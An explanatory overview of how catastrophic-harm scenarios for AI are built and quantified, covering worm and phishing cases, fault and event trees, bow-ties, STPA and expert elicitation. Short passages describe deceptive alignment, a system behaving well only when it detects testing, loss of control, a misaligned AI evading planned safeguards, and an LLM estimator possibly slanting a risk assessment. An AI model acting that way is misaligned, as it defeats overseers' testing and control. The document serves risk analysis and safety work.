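# Catastrophic-harm scenarios in AI risk assessment: how they are built and what they justify

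## What a catastrophic-harm scenario is

A catastrophic-harm scenario is a step-by-step account of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could contribute to mass death, very large economic loss or the failure of essential services. AI developers write these scenarios to decide which abilities of a model to test for and which safeguards to build. Lawmakers also rely on them, but mostly do not prescribe how to write them. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the practice of splitting a disaster into steps and giving each a probability comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. Engineers in those industries could list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody has a comparable list for general-purpose AI systems, which operate in open-ended settings, so AI scenarios depend more on judgement.

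### The parts of a scenario

The following short scenario is condensed from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). A developer releases an AI model that is good at finding flaws in widely used software and writing code to exploit them. Anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards against misuse. A moderately skilled hacker uses it to write exploit code they could not have written alone, and builds a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm reaches many computers and encrypts or wipes their data. Businesses stop work, lose revenue and pay for repairs.

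The hazard, or potential source of harm, is the model's ability to write that code. The conditions that must hold before anything goes wrong are open access to the model, missing safeguards, a flaw in software that runs on more than ten million machines, and a person willing to do the damage. The intermediate events run from the hacker's first success to the loss of data. Barriers are anything that might break this chain. For example, the developer could keep the model on its own servers and train it to refuse such requests, or software makers could find the flaw first and issue a fix. The harm is the resulting economic damage.

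Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, ask for all five parts, with the events in causal order and a mark at each point where a barrier may hold or fail. Readers can dispute a step, or put a barrier there, only if the scenario includes it. Touzet and colleagues found that published AI scenarios usually leave out some of the chain between hazard and harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly complains that discussions of human extinction seldom include the steps from today's systems to the catastrophe.

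Many specialists would call a fuller version of this account a threat model, because the hacker intends the damage. Halstead and Righetti use the term more broadly, for any systematic explanation of how an ability leads to damage, with some idea of how large and likely the damage is.

### Risk as three answers

In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed that to state a risk is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. In symbols, risk is a set of triplets,

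R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The scenario answers "what can happen?" and leaves the other two questions open. However vivid the worm story is, a reader cannot learn from it whether to expect such a worm once in a decade or once in a thousand years.

"The risk from AI" covers every scenario, so any single scenario is only part of it, and an incomplete list understates the total.

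Some definitions of risk leave out the scenario. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which works well enough for a product with a long accident record, but advanced AI has hardly any record. Touzet and colleagues argue that in such a field, assessors have to set out the chain of events before they estimate probabilities, because the probabilities that matter are conditional. An expert can try to estimate the chance that a hacker obtains the code given that the model is public, and then the chance that the worm spreads given that the hacker has the code. The same expert has nothing definite to estimate if asked only for "the probability of an AI catastrophe".

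### Forecasts, risk models and safety cases

A forecast gives a probability or date for an event and need not explain how the event comes about. Halstead and Righetti collected forecasts alongside their scenario by asking cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop the most powerful kind of exploit within three months of full-time work. They asked between July 2025 and January 2026, and the median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed a sharp rise in this ability in 2026, Halstead and Righetti judged both dates conservative. The scenario did not need correcting, because its chain of events is the same whichever year it starts.

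Respondents had to assume that the capability existed and estimate the damage that would follow. Their estimates are conditional on that assumption and are not predictions that a worm will come.

A risk model is a scenario with likelihoods and damages attached. Touzet and colleagues argue that neither part is much use alone, because the numbers by themselves give a patchy picture, and a scenario without them cannot support a choice between costs, risks and benefits. Most work on AI catastrophe still has only the scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe this work as primarily qualitative, with few methods for comparing the importance of different scenarios, which makes it hard to use for deciding what to guard against first.

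A safety case, unlike a scenario, starts from the claim that a system is safe for a given use and supports it with a structured argument and evidence. The author splits a claim, for example that a model cannot help a hacker build a worm of this kind, into smaller claims and gathers evidence for each. The author should also list "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail, and this step begins to resemble scenario building. Touzet and colleagues think the resemblance is limited, because someone who builds a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that would make the claim credible, and often replaces an untestable claim with a related one that can be tested. They also repeat the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a compelling case for safety can hide plausible failures no one has examined. A developer can reduce that danger by building the scenarios first and then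 addressing them in the safety case.

### Why a high test score is not a measure of risk

A capability score records how a model performed on a test, such as the share of a set of hacking problems it solved. A high score is evidence of a hazard. An estimate of risk also has to specify who would misuse the ability, what they would attack, which barriers they would meet and how much damage would result. Risk is expressed in probabilities and amounts of harm, which a percentage of problems solved does not measure. Touzet and colleagues therefore place scores among the inputs to a risk model.

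Suppose two companies have models with identical scores. One company publishes its model for anyone to download, without safeguards. The other keeps its model on its own servers, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and works to stop users from getting round the refusals. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents to make roughly this comparison. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster rated the guarded release as less risky, a difference that no test of the models' hacking ability would have detected. Respondents disagreed widely about how much less risky it was, and several expected sophisticated attackers to get past the safeguards anyway.

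Defenders can also use the ability to find and repair flaws. Chin classes model capabilities as hazards because they may or may not lead to harm.

A low test score is weak reassurance because testers may fail to draw out what a model can do, and users may later find better tools to combine it with. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

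Capability findings nevertheless drive decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for the most serious risks, pairs capability thresholds with the risks associated with them. One of its cybersecurity thresholds is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, and the associated risk is that attacks multiply and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to meet the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. This finding was enough to require stronger safeguards, and a company can test for such an ability before release, when there are no damages to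 count. But the finding doesn't include an estimate of the number of attacks per year or the cost per attack.

### Baseline and marginal risk

Worms did damage long before AI could write code. Between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anything from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Nobody should charge all the danger of worms to AI, then, and analysts split the total in two. Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI capability in question. Marginal risk is what the capability adds. With invented figures:

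- Without the capability, a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack gives an expected loss of $200 million a year: the baseline risk.
- With the capability, the chance is 6% and the expected loss $600 million a year, so the marginal risk is $400 million a year.

The threefold rise is hypothetical but plausible. When Halstead and Righetti asked how likely it was that at least one worm attack would cost $10 billion or more in 2026, the median estimate roughly tripled once respondents assumed that the capability was widely available. Median expected damages from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, and Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude. Knowing the baseline as well as the multiplier also helps, since a one-in-a-million chance is still very small when tripled.

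The choice of baseline can matter as much as the capability. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to imagine no further improvement in AI, so their baseline already includes the models that existed when they ran the survey. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses an earlier baseline. Under it, a harm is "net new" only if it is out of reach for people who have existing tools, such as those of 2021, but no access to frontier AI. A model can add a great deal to the tools of 2021 but very little to those of last month. If every developer used its rivals' latest models as the baseline, each could truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero while the total risk kept rising. A fixed baseline from well before the current models avoids this, but it attributes to each new model some risk that its predecessors already created.

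The baseline is also hard to measure. Touzet and colleagues point out that data are often lacking even for the version of a scenario without AI assistance, so the estimates with and without it may both be guesses.

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has one of the lowest and attaches publishing and reporting duties to it (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). OpenAI uses two thresholds because it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws such as California's and the Preparedness Framework to express its own priorities. When it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Academic definitions, such as Chin's, can set far higher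 thresholds.

| Source | Harm to people | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
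| Chin | Several million deaths, as an example | Severe disruption of the social and political global order |

The numbers of deaths in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of tens of thousands. The thresholds also change over time. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 gives a threshold of more than 100 people, which amendments later lowered to 50. The Preparedness Framework figures date from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the document.

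Whether the worm scenario counts as catastrophic depends on the definition. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, and that worst-case versions might have cost around $100 billion. A new worm on NotPetya's scale would cause ten times the losses in SB 53's dollar threshold, but at most a twentieth of the "hundreds of billions" in the Preparedness Framework. Even the worst case would fall short of that wording, although Halstead and Righetti paraphrase OpenAI's threshold as more than $100 billion, which would put their worst case at about the threshold. Under Chin's definition, none of these worms is a catastrophe unless the disruption spreads far beyond the economic losses.

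Under SB 53, however, a large financial loss is not enough to meet the definition. The law covers harm from a single incident, and only if the AI model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has evaded its developer's or user's control, or has carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, a hacker who directs the model throughout and releases the worm in person provides that oversight. That $10 billion worm could therefore fall outside the definition, even though it would qualify if it came from an AI agent acting alone. The dollar totals are also not quite comparable, because Halstead and Righetti count lost revenue and reduced consumption, while the statute counts damage to or loss of property.

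OpenAI defends its high threshold as a way to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. A low threshold has the practical advantage that past events have already crossed it. An analyst who predicts a computer worm that causes a billion dollars in damage can check the prediction against WannaCry and NotPetya. No AI-caused event has killed several million people, so an estimate for one has to rest almost entirely on reasoning.

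## How scenarios are found and laid out

Far more chains of events could cross the threshold for catastrophic harm than anyone has time to write down, whether an analyst sets it at fifty deaths or at several million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) attributes part of this difficulty to general-purpose models, whose developers have to look for risks across all possible uses. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and its reports describe how such companies choose which scenarios to write.

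### Working backwards and working forwards

Analysts can begin with an outcome they fear, such as a cyberattack that crashes the financial markets, and ask how AI might help bring it about. They can also begin with something a model is good at and ask what people might do with it, or what might go wrong by accident. They can reach the worm scenario by working back from losses like NotPetya's or forward from a model's skill at writing exploit code.

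Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods of both kinds from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. For working backwards they recommend the fishbone diagram. The feared event goes at the head of the fish, and broad categories of cause, such as equipment, people and management, branch off the spine. The analyst fills in each category by asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. For an aircraft tyre failure, the equipment branch might lead to mismatched tyres, then to someone who replaced an old tyre with a newer version. An AI company could put "AI system seeks power" at the head. The method is quick, but an analyst who forgets a category misses every cause in it. The diagram also cannot show feedback loops, such as a race in which each company reacts to the others.

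Koessler and Schuett describe scenario analysis, a method for working forwards. The analyst picks a few driving forces, such as regulation and the open release of models, and combines their possible settings in every consistent way. Two forces with two settings each give four scenarios. A group then discusses what risks each scenario would create. There is little evidence that scenarios produced this way come true, so they are poor predictions, but they can still serve as a warning if events keep following one of them.

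Analysts who only work backwards from harms they already fear will not find new ones. Working forwards from a capability can reveal unfamiliar harms, but most uses of a capability do not lead to catastrophe, so much of the effort goes into harmless cases. According to the Frontier Model Forum, effective work usually combines the two.

### Sorting scenarios and searching for gaps

Analysts can sort existing scenarios by actor, target and method. Touzet and colleagues describe a safety-case template by Goemans and others that does this for cyberattacks, specifying an attacker, route to harm and target in each scenario. Sorting makes gaps visible, so if no scenario has a state as its attacker, analysts can check whether the omission was deliberate.

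Chin sorts catastrophic risks along seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm;
- whether the model does harm by succeeding at something or by failing;
- whether a human, an AI system or both are acting;
- whether one agent is involved or several;
- whether causes run in a straight line or feed back on each other;
- whether the harm spreads to outsiders;
- whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on effect.

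Assigning these labels takes judgement. For example, Chin classes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning that the harm stays mostly with those directly involved in the activity. But most victims of such a weapon would have had no part in the activity.

Sorting only rearranges what somebody has already thought of. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a systematic search. Their framework, "PRA for AI", takes its name from probabilistic risk assessment, the step-by-step method of the nuclear and aerospace industries. It divides an AI system and its surroundings into "aspects" of four kinds:

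- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of biology or of software flaws;
- affordances, the inputs, settings and surroundings through which the system can act;
- impact domains, the parts of individual life, society or the biosphere where harm would occur.

The taxonomy has five levels, from these four categories down to single hazards. The upper levels are meant to be comprehensive. The lower levels contain examples, and assessors add other hazards relevant to the system under review. They draw on catalogues of cyberattack methods, records of past AI incidents and expert advice.

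Assessors then take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed and ask what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this "bottleneck analysis", although "bottleneck" more often means the hardest step in a scenario. To avoid missing combinations, assessors also ask whether two aspects together are more dangerous than either alone. They consider harm from competence, when a system carries out a bad plan well, and from incompetence, when it gets a good plan wrong. Ordinary testing is better at catching incompetence because testers can count errors, whereas a harmful success may look like good performance.

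The framework favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Each pathway therefore gets less detail than it would in a study of a single threat, such as Halstead and Righetti's work on worms. Wisakanto and colleagues also consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, so analysts can use the taxonomy to organise their search for scenarios but not to show that they have found them all.

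### What a threat scenario should specify

Once analysts have chosen a scenario, they have to decide how much to put in it. In its report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum says that the work typically starts from the most severe outcomes. Companies can look for these in past attacks such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm, in surveys of experts, and in workshops for AI researchers and security specialists. Each scenario should then specify:

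- the threat actor;
- the vulnerabilities the actor exploits;
- the attack techniques;
- the stages of the attack, in order;
- the estimated impact.

The report on thresholds adds the tasks the attacker would use AI for, the model capabilities involved and any other tools the attacker would need.

The Frontier Model Forum also wants authors to state their assumptions, including the skills, tools and money an attack requires and how capable the attacker is, because a scenario about a novice calls for different safeguards from one about a state. The author should then identify the stages where AI help would be necessary or would make a large difference. Bottlenecks matter most, because a model that removes one can enable people to complete an attack they otherwise could not. A company that knows the bottleneck can test whether its model helps attackers overcome it and concentrate safeguards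 there. It should revise the scenario as attackers change their methods.

This list overlaps with the five parts that Touzet and colleagues ask for, but it has no entry for barriers, which the forum handles separately as safeguards. It also assumes an attacker, so it does not fit accidents. It includes the size of the harm but not its likelihood.

### Fault trees

A written scenario follows one path from hazard to harm. Engineers in nuclear power and chemical processing draw diagrams that show many paths at once, and several groups have tried to adapt such diagrams to AI.

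A fault tree begins with an undesired event, the "top event", and works down to its causes through logic gates. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur. Under an OR gate, one is enough. Suppose that a hospital loses power (T) if the grid fails (G) and its backup fails too, and that the backup fails if the generator does not start (S) or the fuel runs out (F). In symbols,

T = G AND (S OR F) = (G AND S) OR (G AND F)

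The right-hand side lists the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. This hospital has two: grid and generator, or grid and fuel. A larger fuel tank makes only the grid-and-fuel combination less likely, while a second, independent grid connection makes both less likely. Analysts can therefore use cut sets to decide which failures to study and fix first.

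Much of a fault tree's meaning depends on its gates, as an AI example from Touzet and colleagues shows. Their top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. They suggest four branches: AI generates convincing fakes AND human overseers fail to detect them OR AI targeting delivers the disinformation to persuadable voters OR a platform's recommendation algorithms amplify it. They give no brackets, and by the usual convention AND binds more tightly than OR. Amplification alone would then be a minimal cut set, enough to destabilise an election without any fakes. If the brackets go around the last three branches, every cut set includes the fakes, so stopping them blocks every path. The example is only an illustration in a table, but anyone using it to choose safeguards would have to decide where the brackets go.

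Fault trees suit systems made of parts with known ways of failing. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast a power network, which an engineer can divide into generators, lines and breakers, with a neural network, which nobody can yet divide that way. An AI system may also fail in a way that is not on the diagram. Many misuse scenarios don't fit naturally in a fault tree because they involve no malfunction, as when a model helps a hacker write working code at the hacker's request.

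Koessler and Schuett object that fault trees and event trees reduce interconnected technical, economic and political causes to linear chains of yes-or-no events, but they think variations on these methods may be very useful. Touzet and colleagues are more favourable because a tree shows which probabilities an analyst needs and how to combine them.

### Event trees

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from a single initiating event to its possible outcomes. At each branch the analyst asks whether something happens or whether a defence works. In the example that Touzet and colleagues give, the initiating event is the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a frontier AI model that can create a sophisticated and convincing phishing scheme (a fraud that tricks people with deceptive messages). Three questions follow:

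1. "Is the model adapted for malicious cyber attacks?"
2. If yes: "Are existing cybersecurity defenses able to detect the novel attack method?"
3. If no: "Is critical national infrastructure compromised?"

They name two possible final outcomes, "minor disruption" and "widespread power grid failure", without tying them to particular branches. The natural reading is this:

| Adapted for attacks? | Defences detect it? | Infrastructure compromised? | Outcome |
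|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not asked | Not asked | None named |
| Yes | Yes | Not asked | None named |
| Yes | No | No | Minor disruption |
| Yes | No | Yes | Widespread power grid failure |

The event tree's three yes-or-no questions produce four paths rather than eight because two of the answers end the tree early. Only one path leads to the catastrophe, and an analyst can see at once that a different answer to any question would avoid it. Analysts can later assign a probability to each answer. They often add a fault tree to explain why a defence in the event tree might fail.

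A yes-or-no question in the tree can also leave out a lot. "Existing defences" covers every organisation an attacker might try, and some will detect the attack while others will not. The question also appears only once, whereas real attackers try repeatedly. Touzet and colleagues themselves point out that after a hundred failed phishing attempts, the next one is different because the attacker has learned from the failures. An event tree also covers only the consequences of the initiating event at its root, so a model with open-ended uses would need a very large number of trees.

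### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram has a critical event at its centre, with a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right. The fault tree shows the causes of the event and the barriers that might prevent it. The event tree shows the consequences and the barriers that might limit the damage. In the example from Touzet and colleagues, the critical event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. One cause is "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The preventive barriers include red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The consequences range up to global catastrophe, and the barriers that might limit them include internationally coordinated shutdown procedures and incident response plans.

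The diagram is simple enough for people outside the engineering team to use, and it quickly shows whether a company has put all its effort into prevention and none into recovery. But it makes the barriers look independent of the causes, which they may not be. A deceptive system might behave well whenever it detects a test, so its deception could both cause the loss of control and defeat the red teaming.

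A bow-tie also needs a single central event, called the knot. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected bow-ties, fault trees and event trees for their own study partly because these methods assume an identifiable triggering event. If a company gradually hands decisions to AI agents, there may be no single moment when it loses control. The central event is hard to place in the published example too, which lists "AI pursues its own goals" as a consequence of losing control, although it could just as well be a cause.

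### Control loops and unsafe actions

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) model a system as controllers that act on a process and receive feedback from it, like a driver who steers and watches the road. They look for inadequate control rather than a broken part, because inadequate control is dangerous whether or not anything has broken.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) sets out the method's four steps for AI. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. Next, they diagram the controllers, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. They then look for *unsafe control actions*, cases in which an action, or the lack of one, leads to a hazard. Finally, they write "loss scenarios" explaining how each unsafe action could happen, for example through missing feedback or a controller's mistaken understanding of the process.

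An unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the context and the hazard it leads to. A controller may fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or act for too long or too short a time. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the controller is an automated filter that checks a model's outputs against company policy. The action is approving an output, and it goes wrong when the filter approves one it should refuse. The context is that a dangerous request is disguised and the human override is delayed. The hazard is that a malicious user gets harmful instructions.

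Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company that uses an AI coding agent on its own software. One of their hazards is that the safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. The corresponding requirement is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual abilities at all times. They also found that delays in monitoring can make a correct intervention useless, as when a supervisor orders the agent to stop after it has already made the change. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise treats errors of timing and duration as especially hard to overcome, because AI systems can act much faster than the people in charge of them. Such a loss can occur even when every component in the loop is working properly, so a fault tree would probably miss it.

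The results of STPA depend heavily on who does it. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which record the analyst's judgements so that others can check them. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it cannot rank the hazards it finds.

The choice of boundary also matters. Carlucci and colleagues draw theirs around the company and treat deaths and damage outside it as losses to society that need a separate analysis. That works for an agent on the company's own servers. But a developer that has published an open-weight model cannot recall the copies and gets little feedback on their use, so there is hardly any control loop left to analyze.

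### Events nobody has imagined

All of these diagrams begin with a top event, an initiating event or a loss that an analyst has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses events that no analyst has thought of. It divides catastrophic events into three classes: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened yet, and those that nobody has imagined, which it labels *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". An event can only move towards the first class. The purpose of speculation is to imagine an event before it happens.

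The writer Nassim Taleb uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to treat the worst event on record as the worst that could occur. Anyone who takes worst cases only from NotPetya and the Morris Worm has this problem.

To show what is at stake, Carpenter and colleagues borrow a standard model of losses from insurance, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, summed from i = 1 to N(t)

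Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophic events by then, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th event. "Poisson" means that events occur at random at a steady average rate, λ, and that one event doesn't change the chance of another. The losses are independent draws from the same probability distribution, with mean ξ. The expected total loss is then λ × ξ × t. In an invented example, one event every fifty years on average (λ = 0.02) and an average loss of $50 billion give an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

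An analyst who relies on the historical record estimates an event's annual rate, λ, as the number of events divided by the number of years. If the true rate is one event in fifty years, a ten-year record contains no events about 82% of the time, and the estimate is then zero.

Carpenter and colleagues' formal result concerns kinds of event that have been imagined but have never occurred. They suppose that an analyst who does not speculate systematically still allows for some fraction, πₖ, of the risk from each such kind k. Compared with someone who speculates, that analyst's estimate of yearly losses is off by

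bias = Σ (πₖ − 1) λₖ ξₖ, summed over every imagined kind k

where λₖ and ξₖ are the estimated rate and average loss. Since πₖ is less than one, every term is negative, and the analyst always underestimates. If the $1 billion a year above comes from an imagined kind of event, and the analyst allows for a quarter of it, the shortfall is $750 million a year. The error comes from counting too few events and not necessarily from misjudging how bad each would be.

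This result is weaker than it looks because it compares the analyst's estimate with the speculative estimate, not with the true loss, which nobody knows. Suppose the speculators have put the rate ten times too high, so the true expected loss is $100 million a year. The analyst who allowed for $250 million is then much closer than the speculators, who estimated $1 billion, yet the formula still gives a bias of $750 million. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the non-speculating analyst cannot produce the better estimate. The case for speculation therefore depends on how well people estimate the expected losses from imagined events.

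### Separating the writers from the pricers

Under the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, insurers already estimate their losses from a fictional attack that is described to them in detail and is unlike any that has occurred. The detail lets each insurer calculate its losses from the policies it has sold, which it could not do from a vague prompt such as "a terrorist attack".

Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for AI. An agency writes a scenario, and a separate group of underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimates its probability and cost. The agency combines these estimates with what it knows about real events, publishes the result and repeats the process. Ideally the scenario includes at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss, so that it can also suggest a remedy. The underwriters would have a harder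 job than in the terrorism exercise, where insurers mainly estimate losses. Insurers have records of which buildings they cover, but not of how often an unprecedented event happens.

Having different people write scenarios and estimate their probability is meant to guard against exaggeration. People who have worked hard to make a disaster convincing may come to find it likely. Carpenter and colleagues are concerned about scenarios so extreme that the estimated loss would lead a regulator to delay or prohibit AI. Underwriters who did not help write a scenario can accept that it is coherent and still give it a probability close to zero.

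This benefit depends on the model's assumption that underwriters become more sceptical as a scenario becomes more exaggerated. If underwriters are as anxious as the writers, independence does not help, and someone who had never speculated might make the better decision. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when few other estimates exist to dilute an inflated one.

The mathematics also depends on assuming that imagined events are never forgotten, rounds of speculation are independent, average losses are finite, and the underwriters' errors in estimating losses cancel out on average. The least realistic assumption is that events arrive at a steady average rate, with no event affecting the chance of another. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new exploit, and that damage to a power grid may spread to financial markets. They maintain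 that speculation still improves the estimates when risks are linked. For given rates and average losses, the links do not change the expected total loss, but they make it more likely that several disasters will happen in the same year, which a government or insurer may be much less able to cope with.

Publishing scenarios is risky because malicious people could learn from them. A misaligned AI system might also avoid the actions its overseers had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some speculation private, although secrecy would make it harder for others to check or improve the work. People who have completed many rounds of speculation may also become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk, since some events will stay unimagined however many rounds they complete.

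## How numbers are put on a scenario

Advanced AI has hardly any accident record, so analysts split a scenario into smaller quantities, look up the ones that do have a record and ask specialists to estimate the rest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step way of doing this. It comes from SaferAI, the research group that also produced Touzet and colleagues' study of risk modelling. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

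### From a scenario to a set of factors

Murray and colleagues began by choosing which scenarios to model. Combining every type of attacker, target and attack on their lists would have given 560, which was too many. They favoured combinations that have been common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The nine that remained ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, with ransomware and the sabotage of infrastructure in between. Because they were selected this way, they are not a fair sample of cybercrime, and the share of them in which AI raises the risk is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole.

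The second step splits each scenario into four quantities:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

AI can act on each of these separately. It might draw in new attackers, let existing ones attack more often, make each attempt more likely to work, or increase the damage. With invented figures:

- Without AI, 100 groups each attack 20 firms a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000. That makes 40 successes and $20 million a year.
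- With AI, 120 groups each attack 25 firms, 3% of attempts succeed and each success costs $600,000. That makes 90 successes and $54 million a year.

No factor rose by more than half, yet the total is 2.7 times as high.

The chance of success is the hardest of the four to estimate as a single number, so Murray and colleagues split it further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 objectives. They include an objective only if failing at it would end the attack.

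How finely to split a scenario is a matter of judgement. Specialists find narrow questions easier to answer, and a fine breakdown shows where the bottleneck is. But a fine breakdown commits the analyst to particular routes, while a specialist who answers a broad question can allow for routes nobody has listed. Bayesian models often include a "leak" term for unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, which amounts to treating every unlisted route as impossible.

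The third step is to estimate a baseline, the value of every factor for attackers who get no real benefit from AI. The sources are incident statistics, government and police reports, and case studies, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. Good data are scarce because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. As a result, hardly anyone knows how often a given step succeeds.

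A specialist reviews each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. He objected to all three. But they tested only one person, and they acknowledge that reviewers who are given a finished model may adjust their own estimates towards its figures.

### Linking AI ability to the factors

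The fourth step is to pick "key risk indicators", which are measurable properties of an AI system that bear on the factors. Murray and colleagues used benchmarks. They would have preferred controlled studies of people attempting a task with and without AI, but these are expensive and soon out of date. They rejected most benchmarks for using multiple-choice questions or relying on another AI system for marking. The two that remained were Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

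Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a great deal in phishing. For factors that depend on deception, the estimators had to guess how persuasive a model would be from its technical skill.

In the fifth step, specialists translate benchmark results into values for the factors. They estimate the chance that a given step of the attack succeeds if the attacker has full use of an AI model, based on the hardest task the model can reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten). They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produces a curve relating ability to risk that also covers models nobody has built yet.

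Murray and colleagues collected the answers in a modified Delphi study. Specialists in a Delphi study first answer alone, then learn what the others think and why, and then answer again. This is meant to let people correct misunderstandings without simply following the most senior person. For each question, the panel gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

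Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached took part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with reasons, for a single scenario, which took up to a month of part-time work. The human panel therefore covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. Its answers were still uneven. One member gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

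For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist then looked through the output for implausible values.

They also ran the simulated panel on the small-firm ransomware scenario to compare it with the human panel. The two panels' probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated panel's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated panel also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI model, which contradicts the question's stipulation that the more capable model can do everything the weaker one can.

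The simulated specialists agreed with each other more than the humans did. Their agreement could reflect accuracy, but one model played all five, so they may share its blind spots. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable model might recognise the exercise as a risk assessment and slant its answers.

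### Beta distributions and Monte Carlo simulation

The sixth step combines the estimates. An answer such as "probably 30%, but it could be 10% or 55%" first has to become a curve that a computer can work with. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The height of the curve at probability p is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

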